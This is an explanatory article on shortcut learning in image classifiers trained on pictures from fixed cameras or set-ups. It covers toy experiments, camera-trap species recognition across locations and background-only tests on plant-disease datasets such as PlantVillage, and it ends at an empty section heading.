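# Shortcut learning in image classifiers from fixed viewpoints, framing and backgrounds

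## What a shortcut is and how a fixed camera creates one

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a machine-learning model relies on a cue that accompanies the right answer in the training data but isn't part of what that answer means. For example, an image classifier, a program that gives a picture one label from a fixed list, may answer "cow" because the picture contains grass. It scores well as long as the cows stand on grass, but fails on a cow on a beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) uses this example and groups many similar failures under this name. Older names for related ideas include dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect.

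Shortcuts are a particular risk in pictures from a fixed camera or a standard set-up, such as a photo bench or an X-ray room. The background, the viewpoint (the camera's position and direction relative to the object) and the framing (where the object lies in the image, how large it is and what surrounds it) repeat from picture to picture. If any of them correlates with a label, a classifier can use it instead of the object to predict that label.

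### Training and testing

To build a classifier, engineers collect pictures and label each one. A neural network then uses many adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn the pixels of a picture into a score for every label. During training, a loss function measures how far the scores are from the correct labels, and an optimiser repeatedly makes small changes to the parameters to reduce that error. Nothing in this procedure refers to objects, so any pixels that help improve the scores can reduce the error.

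Engineers usually measure a classifier's accuracy on a random share of the images held back from training. This is an in-distribution (ID) test, because the test images were produced in the same way as the training images. It detects ordinary overfitting, where a network has in effect memorised its training images and fails on new ones of the same kind. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses images in which a specified factor, such as camera angle or location, differs from training.

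Shortcuts and view overfitting can both go unnoticed in an ID test and show up only in an OOD test. A *shortcut* is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of what the label means, so it fails when conditions change. *View overfitting* is failure on new camera angles because the training data didn't include them, whether or not the view predicted the label.

Suppose a shop photographs cups and bowls from straight above, all on the same white table. The table and angle are the same for both classes, so a classifier can only use the objects to predict the label. It may still fail on a cup seen from the side, a problem called view overfitting. If the shop instead photographs its cups from above and its bowls from the side, the angle predicts the label, and the classifier could use it as a shortcut.

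Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, find three definitions of a shortcut in use: a feature that gives high accuracy on in-distribution data but fails when the distribution shifts, a feature whose link to the label is not causal, and a feature that small adversarial changes to the image can disrupt. Grass behind a cow fits the first two definitions.

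### Stars and moons

Geirhos and colleagues illustrate shortcut learning with a toy experiment. They trained a small network of three fully connected layers to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner, and the moons were in the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its performance collapsed when the researchers moved the objects to the other class's corners.

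The paper's text and the figure in its published version differ on how far the network's performance collapsed. The text reports "random guessing" once location is controlled for, but in the figure the network labels every moved star as a moon and every moved moon as a star. A rule based only on location would produce both results under different tests. It would get every picture wrong if the two classes swapped corners, and half of them right if position were unrelated to class.

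A fully connected layer gives each pixel its own weight, so such a network could do this just by adding up the brightness in two corners and subtracting the brightness in the other two. To recognise a shape, it would have to compare neighbouring pixels wherever the object appears in the image.

Location and shape nevertheless both solved the task as set. The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, by three of the paper's authors, concludes that there is therefore no reason to expect the network to settle on shape. People expect it to because of their own assumptions, not because of anything in the labelled pictures. Geirhos and colleagues also identify a third rule, counting white pixels, which works because the moons are smaller than the stars. An ID test cannot distinguish between the three rules, and each OOD test rules out only the cue that it varies. For example, randomising the size of the objects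 defeats the pixel count but not the location rule.

Convolutional networks, the usual type of network for images, apply the same small filters all over the picture. According to a footnote in the preprint, this design would prevent the shortcut. Elsewhere, the preprint makes the weaker claim that convolutions make location harder to use.

ID tests can miss differences on more than toy pictures. *Beyond the Training Cameras* (2026) reports on small probes that predict the viewing direction from a vision model's internal features. On camera positions like those used to fit the probe, these features and a few simple image measurements worked equally well. Their results differed only on positions outside that range.

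### When a cue becomes a shortcut

A cue is likely to become an unnoticed shortcut when it correlates with the label, a network can extract it easily, and the test set preserves the correlation. The last condition does not affect what the network learns, but it prevents testing from revealing the shortcut.

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) call the first two conditions *predictivity* and *availability*. Predictivity is how reliably a cue indicates the training label, and availability is how easily a model can extract the cue from the input. To vary them separately, the researchers made pictures containing one circle and one square at random positions. The colour of each shape gave evidence about the label, and the circle was made larger so that it was more available. A ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, relied on the circle more than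 the statistics justified, even when the circle's colour was the less reliable of the two. In simpler experiments with numerical data, linear models were relatively free of this bias, but a single hidden layer with a nonlinear unit was enough to produce it.

The size effect matters for backgrounds, which usually cover more of a picture than the object does. Hermann and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird pictures with land or water behind the bird. They kept the bird 99% predictive of the label and made the background increasingly predictive. Accuracy rose on pictures where bird and background agreed and fell on pictures where they conflicted, much more sharply than for a statistically optimal classifier. When they shrank the background or removed its colour, accuracy on the conflicting pictures recovered somewhat.

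Predictivity and availability are hard to separate in practice, though. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut's measured availability was higher when the shortcut correlated more strongly with the label.

*Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest demonstration that a test set with the same shortcut as the training data can make a worse classifier look better. The researchers recompressed the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with 22 different JPEG settings, which leave traces that are largely invisible to people. They assigned each class one setting and varied, between training runs, how often its pictures received that setting rather than a random one. As the link between class and compression grew stronger, accuracy rose on test pictures with the same link. On the original test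 pictures, accuracy held steady while the link was weak, then fell.

Fixed cameras easily meet all three conditions. Biologists, for example, photograph wild animals with camera traps, each fixed in one place. Different places attract different animals, so the background correlates with the label. The background is also large and nearly identical from frame to frame, which makes it easy to extract. When engineers split the pictures at random, frames from the same camera land in both the training and test sets, so the correlation also holds in the test set.

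A standard set-up can also create a shortcut. If a laboratory photographs one class in the morning and the next in the afternoon, each class has its own light, distance and table, which a classifier can use to tell the classes apart. A random split puts images from both sessions in both the training and test sets, so the shortcut also works on the test images.

A fixed camera creates a shortcut only when the camera, the place or the session varies with the label. If one camera films every class equally often against the same wall, the background is constant and cannot help a classifier tell the classes apart. Correlations between label and camera can also arise in images collected without a planned set-up. In about 40 million web images with camera data, Stojnić and colleagues found that pictures with captions about football tended to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.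 They then trained networks on three subsets of these images. The stronger the correlation between subject and camera settings, the more the camera type of competing pictures interfered with matching pictures by content.

### Two cues in numbers

A small calculation shows why a classifier that works properly ends up relying on the background. In this example, two classes are equally common, and the background matches the label in 90% of the training images. A cue from the object, such as a blurred outline, is right 80% of the time, and the two cues err independently given the label.

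The best way to combine independent cues is to add their log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance that a cue is right divided by the chance that it is wrong. The background gets a weight of ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 and the object ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. When the two cues agree, the weights add to 3.58 and the classifier is right about 97% of the time. When they conflict, the classifier follows the background because it has the larger weight. The classifier therefore gives the answer that the background suggests whether the cues agree or conflict, and its accuracy is the share of images in which the background matches the label.

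| Test condition | Background matches label | Accuracy with both cues | Accuracy with object only |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| Background uninformative | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Correlation reversed | 10% | 10% | 80% |

No other rule based on these two cues scores higher on the training data than the classifier that uses both. Hermann and colleagues allow for this by measuring a model's shortcut bias as its reliance on the shortcut cue minus that of an optimal classifier. The classifier in the table therefore has a bias of zero, but it still fails as soon as the background stops matching. The experiment with circles and squares shows that real networks can do worse, relying on the easy cue even where the object is the better one.

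Removing the shortcut lowers in-distribution accuracy from 90% to 80%. The object-only classifier will be more accurate in use only if the background matches the label in fewer than 80% of images. Even then, a team that ranks its models by in-distribution accuracy will reject it. Average accuracy also doesn't show which images a classifier gets wrong. In the 10% of training images where background and label disagree, the classifier that uses both cues is wrong on every image, while the object-only classifier is right on 80% of them. Researchers therefore often report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of label and cue where the classifier does worst, for example waterbirds on land.

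A similar trade-off appears in real models. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports fine-tuning two vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, on training sets with a growing share of images that contain a misleading cue. Accuracy rose on misleading images, including those with types of cue absent from the fine-tuning, and fell on ordinary ones. The paper suggests that part of the models' accuracy on ordinary images may come from shortcuts. That is plausible, but each misleading image replaced an ordinary one, so some of the drop may instead come from training on fewer ordinary images.

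The object cue is also present throughout the calculation, with a weight of 1.39, but it never determines the outcome. *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues* (2023) reports a similar pattern in skin-cancer images. Models learned robust features under both strong and weak bias, but still used the spurious ones when the test images contained them.

### Why a drop on new views does not prove a shortcut

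Suppose a classifier scores 90% on pictures from its training cameras and 60% on pictures from a new one. The new camera breaks any link between place and label that existed in the training pictures, and it also shows the objects from angles those pictures never covered. Either change could explain the 30-point drop.

Work on distribution shift formally separates two kinds of shift. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) defines *diversity shift* as features occurring in only one of the training and test sets, and *correlation shift* as features occurring in both but with different labels. It measures diversity shift by how much probability the two sets place on the unshared features, and correlation shift by how much the label probabilities differ for the shared features, with less weight for features that are rare in either set. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (2021)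 makes a similar separation. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) illustrates it with a training set that contains only red squares, yellow ellipses and blue hearts. A blue square then tests whether a model relies on the link between colour and shape, and a green square tests how it handles a colour absent from the training set.

View overfitting is a failure under diversity shift, and a shortcut fails most plainly under correlation shift. These pairings are inexact because a shift is a difference between two datasets, while a shortcut is something a classifier has learned. A classifier that relied on familiar backgrounds may or may not fail on a background unlike any of them. In the calculation above, accuracy is 80% when the background carries no evidence either way, because the decision then depends on the object, but 50% when familiar backgrounds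 are assigned at random. In the skin-cancer experiments, too, unseen patterns in the test images could reduce the models' reliance on spurious cues. A test in an entirely new place can therefore make a shortcut look less serious than it is, or produce a failure that looks like a shortcut but has another cause.

Identifying the kind of shift matters when choosing a remedy. Ye and colleagues compared ordinary training with a range of methods meant to improve OOD accuracy, and most of the methods beat ordinary training on at most one of the two kinds of shift.

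To show that a classifier uses a shortcut, a test has to break the link between cue and label while keeping everything else familiar. To test for a background shortcut, one can keep each object at a viewpoint from the training set and place it on a training background from the other class. This produces a counterfactual image, a copy with only one factor changed. Overfitting to viewpoints cannot explain a failure, since every viewpoint appeared in training. If accuracy falls below chance and the wrong answers match the new background's class, the classifier is using the background to choose its answer. Cutting and pasting can itself cause errors, so the test needs a control in which each object is pasted onto a different background from its own class.

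In a background-only test, researchers train or test a classifier on image regions that do not contain the object. This test is easier to run but provides weaker evidence. Accuracy above chance shows that the background predicts the label and that a network can extract this information. It does not show whether a classifier given the whole image relies on the background.

When the suspected cue is the viewpoint itself, editing the image is harder, and it is better to control which views appear in the training set. Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020), in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, arrange their images in a grid with categories as rows and viewpoints as columns, then withhold some cells for testing. In their opening example, a network is trained on one car model seen only from the front and another seen only from the side, and must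 then identify the first car from the side. The view predicts the label perfectly in training, but the network has also never seen the first car from the side, so either fact could explain a failure. Training on more combinations reduces both problems. With the number of training images held constant, it raised accuracy on the withheld combinations and lowered it on the familiar ones. The paper attributes the drop to a harder task, so lower in-distribution accuracy does not prove that a shortcut has gone.

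A second training set with the same narrow views for every class can separate the two explanations, because the view then does not predict the label. Any drop in accuracy that remains on new angles is due to view overfitting, and if it is much smaller than before, the difference is a fair estimate of the shortcut's contribution. Luo (2025), in *Viewpoint Diversity Improves Convolutional Neural Network*, uses controlled camera ranges of this sort and renders each object equally often in every scene.

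## Camera traps: recognising the place instead of the animal

A camera trap is a camera that biologists leave in one spot, often for months, to take pictures when a sensor detects heat or movement. Nobody aims it at each animal, so every picture shows the same ground, plants and horizon from the same height and angle. Only the light, the season and the animal change. Wind and warm air also trigger the sensor, so many pictures contain no animal.

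One project can run hundreds of cameras, and sorting the pictures by hand takes so long that biologists want a classifier to do it. But because different places attract different animals, the classifier can learn to recognise each place and guess the animal usually seen there, which doesn't help at a new camera.

### Splitting the pictures by location

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, measured how much accuracy a classifier loses on pictures from a new camera. They used 57,868 pictures from 20 cameras in the American Southwest, with 15 animal classes and an "empty" class. They trained on pictures that ten of the cameras took on even-numbered days, and used the same cameras' pictures from odd-numbered days as the in-distribution (ID) test. Nine other cameras supplied the out-of-distribution (OOD) test, and the researchers used the twentieth to decide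 when to stop training. Alternating the days kept the seasons the same in the training set and the ID test. Splitting the pictures at a single date instead made the test harder, because vegetation and species changed over the year.

The classifier was an Inception-v3 convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet. After the researchers removed the empty pictures, it correctly classified 80.9% of pictures from the training cameras and 59.0% of pictures from new cameras. Its error rate was more than twice as high on the new cameras, at 41.0% compared with 19.1%.

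More pictures from the same places helped little. In a version of the experiment with pictures cropped around the animal, using all the training pictures instead of a quarter of them raised accuracy at new cameras from 80.6% to 83.4%. Increasing the number of training cameras from two to ten made hardly any difference, although the researchers expected many more than ten to narrow the gap.

*Standing on Open Shoulders* (Fergus, 2026), a study of classifiers for British wildlife, cites a similar result from Schneider and colleagues. On images from Parks Canada, their best model's accuracy fell from 95.6% at the training locations to 68.7% at new ones, a loss that a random split would have hidden.

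The new cameras in the 2018 experiment differed from the old ones in height and distance as well as background. Night lighting also varied, with some cameras using infrared and others a white flash. In one of the errors that Beery and colleagues illustrate, the network labelled a bobcat in an unfamiliar pose as a raccoon. View overfitting could explain this error without a background shortcut.

### Finding the animal before naming it

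The same researchers also trained detectors, which draw boxes around animals, and found that detecting an animal carries over to new places much better than naming it. Mean average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more of the animals and draws fewer false boxes, fell only from about 77% at the training cameras to about 71% at the new ones. The difference almost vanished when the researchers gave credit for the most confident box in each burst of pictures.

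Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, built a remedy on this difference. They proposed one general detector for use everywhere, followed by a classifier that each project trains on a smaller set of local pictures. Most current systems work this way, and Fergus's British system is typical:

1. MegaDetector, a widely used detector trained on millions of pictures from many projects, searches the whole picture and draws boxes around animals, people and vehicles. It does not name species.
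2. The software keeps animal boxes above a confidence threshold, widens each by 20% of its longer side and extends it to a square.
3. It cuts out the square and resizes it to the input size of the classifier.
4. The classifier gives the crop a species label. If the picture contains several animals, the most confident box decides the label of the picture.
5. If the detector finds nothing, the software labels the picture "empty".

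Beery and colleagues tested the idea in 2018 with hand-drawn boxes. In *Towards Zero-Shot Camera Trap Image Categorization* (2024), Vyskočil and Picek repeated the comparison on the same dataset with MegaDetector's boxes. In another version, they used Segment Anything, a model that outlines objects, to erase the remaining background from the crop. The table gives the 2018 results for Inception-v3 and the 2024 results for BEiTV2, a newer type of network.

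| Classifier and input | Accuracy at training cameras | Accuracy at new cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, whole picture | 80.9% | 59.0% |
| Inception-v3, hand-drawn box | 91.9% | 80.4% |
| BEiTV2, whole picture | 85.9% | 53.0% |
| BEiTV2, MegaDetector crop | 90.1% | 75.0% |
| BEiTV2, crop with background erased | 89.2% | 75.5% |

Cropping cut the gap between old and new cameras roughly in half in both studies. The BEiTV2 figures for new cameras warrant some caution because they come from a single camera, the only one in the dataset's validation set outside the training locations.

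The gain also has two possible causes, because cropping both removes most of the background and magnifies the animal. These networks shrink each picture to a small square, 224 pixels wide for BEiTV2. An animal that spans a tenth of the picture's width is then about 22 pixels across, whereas in a crop it fills most of the square. The extra detail probably explains much of the improvement at the training cameras, where the background did not hurt accuracy, and it must explain some of the improvement at the new ones.

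Erasing the rest of the background to test whether the pixels around the animal still matter gave mixed results. Accuracy at the new camera rose by half a point for BEiTV2 but fell by 4.4 and 2.7 points for two other networks. The segmentation model, Segment Anything, often failed on infrared pictures and small animals, so the erasing sometimes removed part of the animal too.

A crop around an animal still contains traces of the place. Grass and branches remain inside the box, and the crop includes more of them if the software widens it. The colour and direction of the light still affect how the animal looks, and the camera's height determines whether the crop shows its back or its flank. Cropping also doesn't change species frequencies. If most of the training crops show deer, a classifier can learn to predict "deer" whenever a crop is unclear, regardless of where the image was taken.

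The detector adds errors of its own. *Camera trap classification with deep learning under ground truth uncertainty* (2026) points out that it may miss the animal in the hardest pictures. In Vyskočil and Picek's tests, one system labelled 49.1% of pictures correctly when it treated every picture without a box as empty, and 67.5% when it used a second classifier on the whole picture instead. The detector can also draw boxes where there is no animal. Fergus's system gave an animal label to 848 of 2,857 empty pictures because its classifier had no "empty" class for rejecting false boxes.

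For some labels, removing the background also removes useful evidence. *The PanAf-SBR Dataset* (2026) reports that deleting the background from camera-trap videos of apes lowered mean average precision for recognising their behaviour from 49.7% to 28.1%. Scores improved only for three kinds of contact between animals, such as being carried. A tree trunk is arguably part of what climbing means, so a model that uses it isn't necessarily taking a shortcut. The case is clearer for species labels, because an animal's species doesn't depend on where it is.

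### One camera over time

Many biologists need a model for cameras they already have, where the scene also changes. Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, tested whether a model keeps working at the same camera over months. From 17 public datasets, they selected 546 cameras that each had more than 1,000 pictures over at least six months, and divided each camera's record into intervals of 30 days or longer. At each step, they let the model train on all labelled pictures up to that point, then tested it on the next interval. The pictures were MegaDetector crops, with each box enlarged by 50% to keep some background. Every species counted equally in the score, however common it was.

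The starting model was BioCLIP 2, which was trained on a large collection of biological images and can identify species at cameras it has never seen. Without further training, it scored above 90% at 161 cameras and between 50% and 80% at another 162. The researchers then chose 20 cameras ranging from easy to hard, where the unmodified model averaged 75.8%. After ordinary fine-tuning on earlier images from each camera, the average on images from the next time interval was 53.2%, and the score was lower at all 20 cameras.

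Two changes together reversed this drop. One was LoRA, which freezes the original network and trains a small set of added parameters, and the other was a loss function that corrects for the number of training pictures of each species. With both, the average rose to 82.2%, and the adapted model beat the unmodified one at 15 of the 20 cameras. The same method reached 90.4% when the training set included pictures from every interval. Part of that difference comes from change over time, and part comes from having more training data.

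Recognising the place does not explain most of these failures, because the place is the same for every species at a single camera and so cannot help a model tell them apart. The season or time of day can help, for example if one species comes only when there is snow on the ground. Species frequencies also matter. On average, the two most common classes made up about 71% of a camera's pictures, and a model that learns to favour them scores much lower on a test that weights all species equally.

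Jeon and colleagues name this imbalance and shifts in both species and backgrounds between intervals as the two main causes. They measured only the shift in species. For each pair of consecutive intervals, they added up the changes in each species' share of the pictures, then averaged these totals. The result is 0 if the mix stays constant and 2 if consecutive intervals have no species in common. Two example cameras scored 0.12 and 0.77. How much the changing backgrounds contributed is unknown. Change over time cannot be the whole explanation, because even after ordinary fine-tuning on pictures from all intervals, the model did worse than the unmodified one at 214 of the 546 cameras.

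### New sites in Britain and Africa

Fergus's British study shows how well a current detect-then-crop system can do at new sites. He started from DeepFaune, an open classifier for European animals, and trained it further on 42,719 crops from 28 British classes. Two versions, v1.2 and v1.3, differ only in the DeepFaune release they started from. The test pictures came from MammalWeb, a project where volunteers share camera-trap pictures, and Fergus checked the labels by hand. He found that 4.8% of the candidate pictures were exact copies of pictures in his own archive and removed every sequence that contained one. That left 20,212 pictures, which covered 14 species and included 2,857 empty frames.

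He compared his models with the latest version of DeepFaune and with SpeciesNet, a global classifier with more than 2,000 labels. The strict score required the exact species, while the like-for-like score also accepted the coarser labels that DeepFaune uses, such as "squirrel" for a grey squirrel. The last column covers 1,850 pictures from contributors with no pictures found in the archive.

| Model | Strict accuracy | Like-for-like accuracy | Like-for-like, separate contributors |
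|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFaune-UK v1.2 | 88.8% | 88.8% | 90.5% |
| DeepFaune-UK v1.3 | 90.6% | 90.6% | 90.6% |
| DeepFaune v1.5.0 | 56.5% | 91.4% | 89.9% |
| SpeciesNet | 59.0% | 73.4% | 79.1% |

The large lead in the strict column is mainly because DeepFaune has no label for several of the species. On equal terms, DeepFaune v1.5.0 was slightly ahead on the full set and slightly behind on the separate contributors. Neither difference was statistically clear once Fergus accounted for the similarity between pictures from the same contributor. Regional training gave users the labels they needed, but there is no clear evidence that it improved the model's performance in new places.

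On held-out crops from his own archive, v1.2 had a macro-F1 of 0.991, against 0.850 on the MammalWeb pictures, but the two tests differ in too many ways for the gap to measure the effect of a new site. (F1 combines the share of a model's answers for a species that are right with the share of that species' pictures it finds, and macro-F1 is the average over species.) The archive test used crops known to contain an animal, while the MammalWeb test included the detector's mistakes. The MammalWeb average also includes a score of zero for muntjac, a small deer that appears in only three pictures. Without muntjac and red squirrel, which also has three pictures, the average for the other twelve species is 0.908. The archive test also included some familiar places, since 16–18% of its pictures shared a camera framing with a training picture.

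As in the 2018 experiment, more pictures of the same kind didn't help. Training on a tenth of the crops gave a macro-F1 of 0.838 on MammalWeb, and training on all of them gave 0.839.

Fergus (2026), in *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure*, reports a harder test. He trained a similar system for 33 African animal classes, keeping each camera's pictures in only one of the training, validation and test sets. He then tested it on 31,131 pictures from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi, which had supplied no training data. It named the species correctly in 90.1% of pictures, against 53.0% for SpeciesNet. Two detectors that found and named animals in a single step, trained on the same regional data, reached about 55%, but they missed the animal altogether in about a quarter of the pictures. Much of the advantage therefore came from MegaDetector finding more of the animals, so the comparison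 is little evidence that cropping prevents background shortcuts. On validation pictures from cameras outside its training set, the classifier's macro-F1 was 0.995, so even a split by camera may be too easy a test if all the cameras belong to the same projects.

### Other explanations for the drop

In his British paper, Fergus attributes the 2018 result of Beery and colleagues largely to backgrounds that models learn to exploit. In his African paper, he says only that classifiers may rely on backgrounds, which fits the evidence better. Beery and colleagues changed the whole location, so they could not separate the effect of the background from that of everything else that changed.

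Accuracy could also fall without any shortcut if the new cameras photographed more of the animals that are hard to identify. Beery and colleagues checked for this and found a similar overall mix of species in their two test sets. The mix still differed greatly between individual cameras, which is what makes the place a useful cue, much like the background in the two-cue calculation. Comparing accuracy species by species also helps rule out this explanation.

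Inoshita, Hisayama and colleagues (2026), in *SatoyamaCT*, used 12,642 crops from three regions of Japan, training on two regions and testing on the third. A simple classifier on top of a fixed network scored 83.9% in Mie and 81.6% in Shizuoka, but only 59.3% in Wakayama. The Mie pictures were photographs and the others were video frames, so the researchers repeated the test with video alone. The classifier still scored 53.1% in Wakayama, against 83.6% in Shizuoka, which rules out the difference between photographs and video as the main cause of Wakayama's lower score.

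They then held out one camera position at a time within Wakayama. A fully fine-tuned network scored between 78.4% and 92.7% at the five positions with the most pictures. The same type of network scored 72.2% on all of Wakayama when it was trained only on video from Shizuoka. The background was new in both tests, so a new background alone does not explain the lower score across regions. Species frequencies are a likely factor, though the training sets also differed in size. Shizuoka's pictures show mainly sika deer and macaques, while Wakayama's show mainly sika deer and wild boar. In the tests on Wakayama, the simple classifier labelled some boar, hares and raccoon dogs as sika deer with 97–99% confidence.

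Poor image quality can cause the same drop, so it helps to check whether people also find the pictures harder. Two experts independently labelled 1,000 of the video crops. Their agreement was 0.69 for Wakayama and 0.67 for Shizuoka, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The Wakayama pictures were no harder for the experts to agree on, even though the classifier did far worse on them.

Lighting has to be controlled for separately, because a new camera may take more of its pictures at night. Inoshita and colleagues isolated its effect by scoring only sika deer. A classifier trained on daytime pictures recognised 63% of the deer in infrared pictures, and one trained on infrared pictures recognised 75% in daytime ones. At six cameras, Jeon and colleagues' adapted model fell more than ten points behind the unmodified one, even with training pictures from every interval. They traced these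 failures to severe mismatches between the training and test pictures, such as one set being mostly daytime and the other mostly night-time.

Distance is harder to rule out. In *To crop or not to crop*, Ahumada, Beery and colleagues (2024) compared whole and cropped pictures on a large scale, and they note that small animals remain difficult to classify. Cropping brings distant animals to the same size as near ones but cannot restore the missing detail, so a fair comparison has to match animals by their size in the original picture. Matching the camera angle is harder still because the angle changes at almost every new location.

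The most direct evidence would come from the cut-and-paste test in the previous section, which changes only the background. The test is fairly easy to run with camera traps, because false triggers supply thousands of empty frames. *The PanAf-FGBG Dataset* (2025) uses such background footage to show that the scene alone predicts ape behaviour better than class frequencies do. For a species classifier, researchers could take a coyote from a camera that mostly records coyotes and paste it into an empty frame from a camera that mostly records raccoons. As a control, they could paste it into an empty frame from a second coyote camera. Both frames would need to match the original in lighting and camera height, because an infrared coyote on a sunlit hillside would look wrong at any location.

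## Plant and crop photographs: predicting the label from the background alone

A photograph of a single leaf on a plain sheet seems to offer a classifier nothing but the leaf. The photographer chooses the background, and a diseased leaf has no natural link to a grey sheet in the way that a coyote has to a dry hillside. But the sheet, the light or the focus may still differ from one disease to the next. A background-only test checks whether such differences predict the label:

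1. Choose regions that do not contain the object, such as the corners of each picture.
2. Train a classifier on these regions alone, giving each the label of its picture.
3. Test it on regions from held-back pictures and compare the result with guessing. If the classes are equally common, guessing scores one divided by the number of classes. If they are not, always giving the most common label scores more, and the classifier has to beat that too.
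4. Repeat the test on sessions, cameras or places that supplied no training pictures.

If accuracy falls to chance in step 4, the classifier had learned to recognise the sessions. If it stays high, the background is correlated with the class across sessions, either because photographers always use the same set-up for that class or because the object naturally occurs in such surroundings.

### Eight pixels from PlantVillage

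PlantVillage is the most widely studied public dataset for recognising plant diseases. It contains 54,305 pictures of single leaves from 14 crops, in 38 classes such as "potato late blight" and "healthy soybean". The photographers picked the leaves, laid them on a grey or black background and took the pictures outdoors with one digital camera, in sun or under cloud. Most published classifiers score above 98% on PlantVillage.

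Noyan (2022), in *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset*, reduced each picture to eight pixels, one from each corner and one from the middle of each side. Noyan then trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on 80% of these reduced pictures, and it classified 49.0% of the rest correctly. Random guessing would score 2.6%. Because the classes differ in size, always guessing the largest one would score higher, but that can't plausibly explain 49%. As a control, Noyan took the same eight pixels from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on uniform backgrounds. The method scored 11.7% there, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits.

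Noyan split the pictures at random, so the experiment stops at step 3. It shows that a classifier can score well on an ordinary PlantVillage test by recognising the set-up. Noyan also predicts large drops in performance on new pictures taken under similar conditions, but a random split cannot test that prediction.

An earlier result also suggests this but is harder to interpret. Noyan reports that Mohanty and colleagues trained a network on PlantVillage and that its accuracy fell from 99% to 31% on pictures from other online sources. Those pictures differed from PlantVillage's in much more than background, so overfitting to the view could account for part of the fall.

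### Patches from eight datasets

Dalal, Okonoda and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification*, fine-tuned four convolutional networks on whole pictures from each of eight plant datasets. They cut patches of 20 by 20 pixels from the four corners and the centre of each test picture, enlarged them to the network's input size and used the networks to classify them. Average accuracy on the patches exceeded random guessing (one divided by the number of classes) in six of the eight datasets. The researchers repeated the test on the four datasets with the widest margins, using the same number of pictures for every class.

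| Dataset | Whole pictures | Patches | Chance | Patches with balanced classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeedCrop | 92.2% | 91.1% | 50.0% | Above chance for two of four networks |
| DeepWeeds | 68.1% | 51.7% | 11.1% | Near chance |
| OpenSprayer | 93.4% | 70.2% | 50.0% | Above chance for all four networks |
| Cassava | 71.3% | 33.6% | 20.0% | Clearly above chance for one network |
| Sugarcane | 77.5% | 16.9% | 9.1% | Not tested |
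| PlantVillage (15 classes) | 87.5% | 12.9% | 6.7% | Not tested |
| Oxford-102 flowers | 86.2% | 1.7% | 1.0% | Not tested |
| PlantDoc | 44.0% | 3.7% | 3.7% | Not tested |

Balancing the classes changes the results considerably. Before balancing, the DeepWeeds networks had apparently given almost every patch the same common label, which requires no information from the patch. On WeedCrop, two networks fell to 50% accuracy and an average precision of 25%, where precision is the share of a model's answers for a class that are right. A classifier that gives everything one label gets exactly these scores, with a precision of 50% for that label and zero for the other. OpenSprayer, a set of weed pictures from a spraying platform, is the only dataset where all four networks kept a clear advantage.

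The PlantVillage margin may also come from unequal classes. *Background Bias Assessment and Mitigation in Plant Disease Detection Using EfficientNet-B0* (Molhi, Gupta and Algumaei, 2026) describes a 15-class version in which the largest class makes up 15.5% of the pictures. Always choosing that class would score higher than the 12.9% achieved with the patch.

Low patch accuracy doesn't show that a dataset is free of background bias either. Noyan's classifier scored 49% on PlantVillage because it trained on background pixels. The networks in the patch test had never seen a magnified corner, so they may have failed on one even if they used the same corner when classifying a whole picture. Some patches, especially those from the centre, also contain part of the plant.

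### Looking for context in hidden neurons

A patch test does not show which features of the patch a network responds to. To identify them, Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, examined the networks' hidden neurons, the units between input and output. They used five of the eight datasets and studied three layers in each of the four networks.

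In each layer, the researchers selected 50 neurons whose activity varied strongly and correlated with the network's confidence. Image-analysis software described every patch with up to 338 measurements, such as edge strength and coarseness of texture. For each neuron, a search program looked for a logical rule, for example that a texture measurement lies in a certain range. The rule had to fit patches that activated the neuron strongly and exclude patches that activated it weakly. The researchers tested the rules on the 30% of patches they had held back, and accepted a rule if the patches that fitted it activated the neuron significantly more than the others did, with at least a medium effect size.

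Of the 48,013 pairings of a neuron with a measurement type that reached this test, 13,164 (27.4%) passed. The average pass rate was 40.2% in the middle layers and 12.0% in the deepest ones. Rules about edges passed most often (64.5%), followed by rules about Gabor filters (60.9%), which detect stripes of a given width and direction. But the researchers let a language model choose which measurements to try at each depth, and as a result they tested edges and Gabor filters only in the middle layers. The high rates could reflect the layer as much as the measurement. The pass rate for one group of texture measurements, tested at all three depths, fell with depth from 55.2% to 33.6%.

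The pass rates did not follow the patch results. Sugarcane had the highest rate (40.5%) and Cassava the lowest (19.2%). Oxford-102, where patches barely beat chance, had a higher rate than OpenSprayer. This is unsurprising because neurons in the middle of a network respond to edges and textures on both soil and leaves. A rule can describe what activates a neuron even if the neuron carries no information about the class. The paper makes no causal claim and proposes changing the identified background features to see whether the predictions change.

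### Recognising the phone that took the picture

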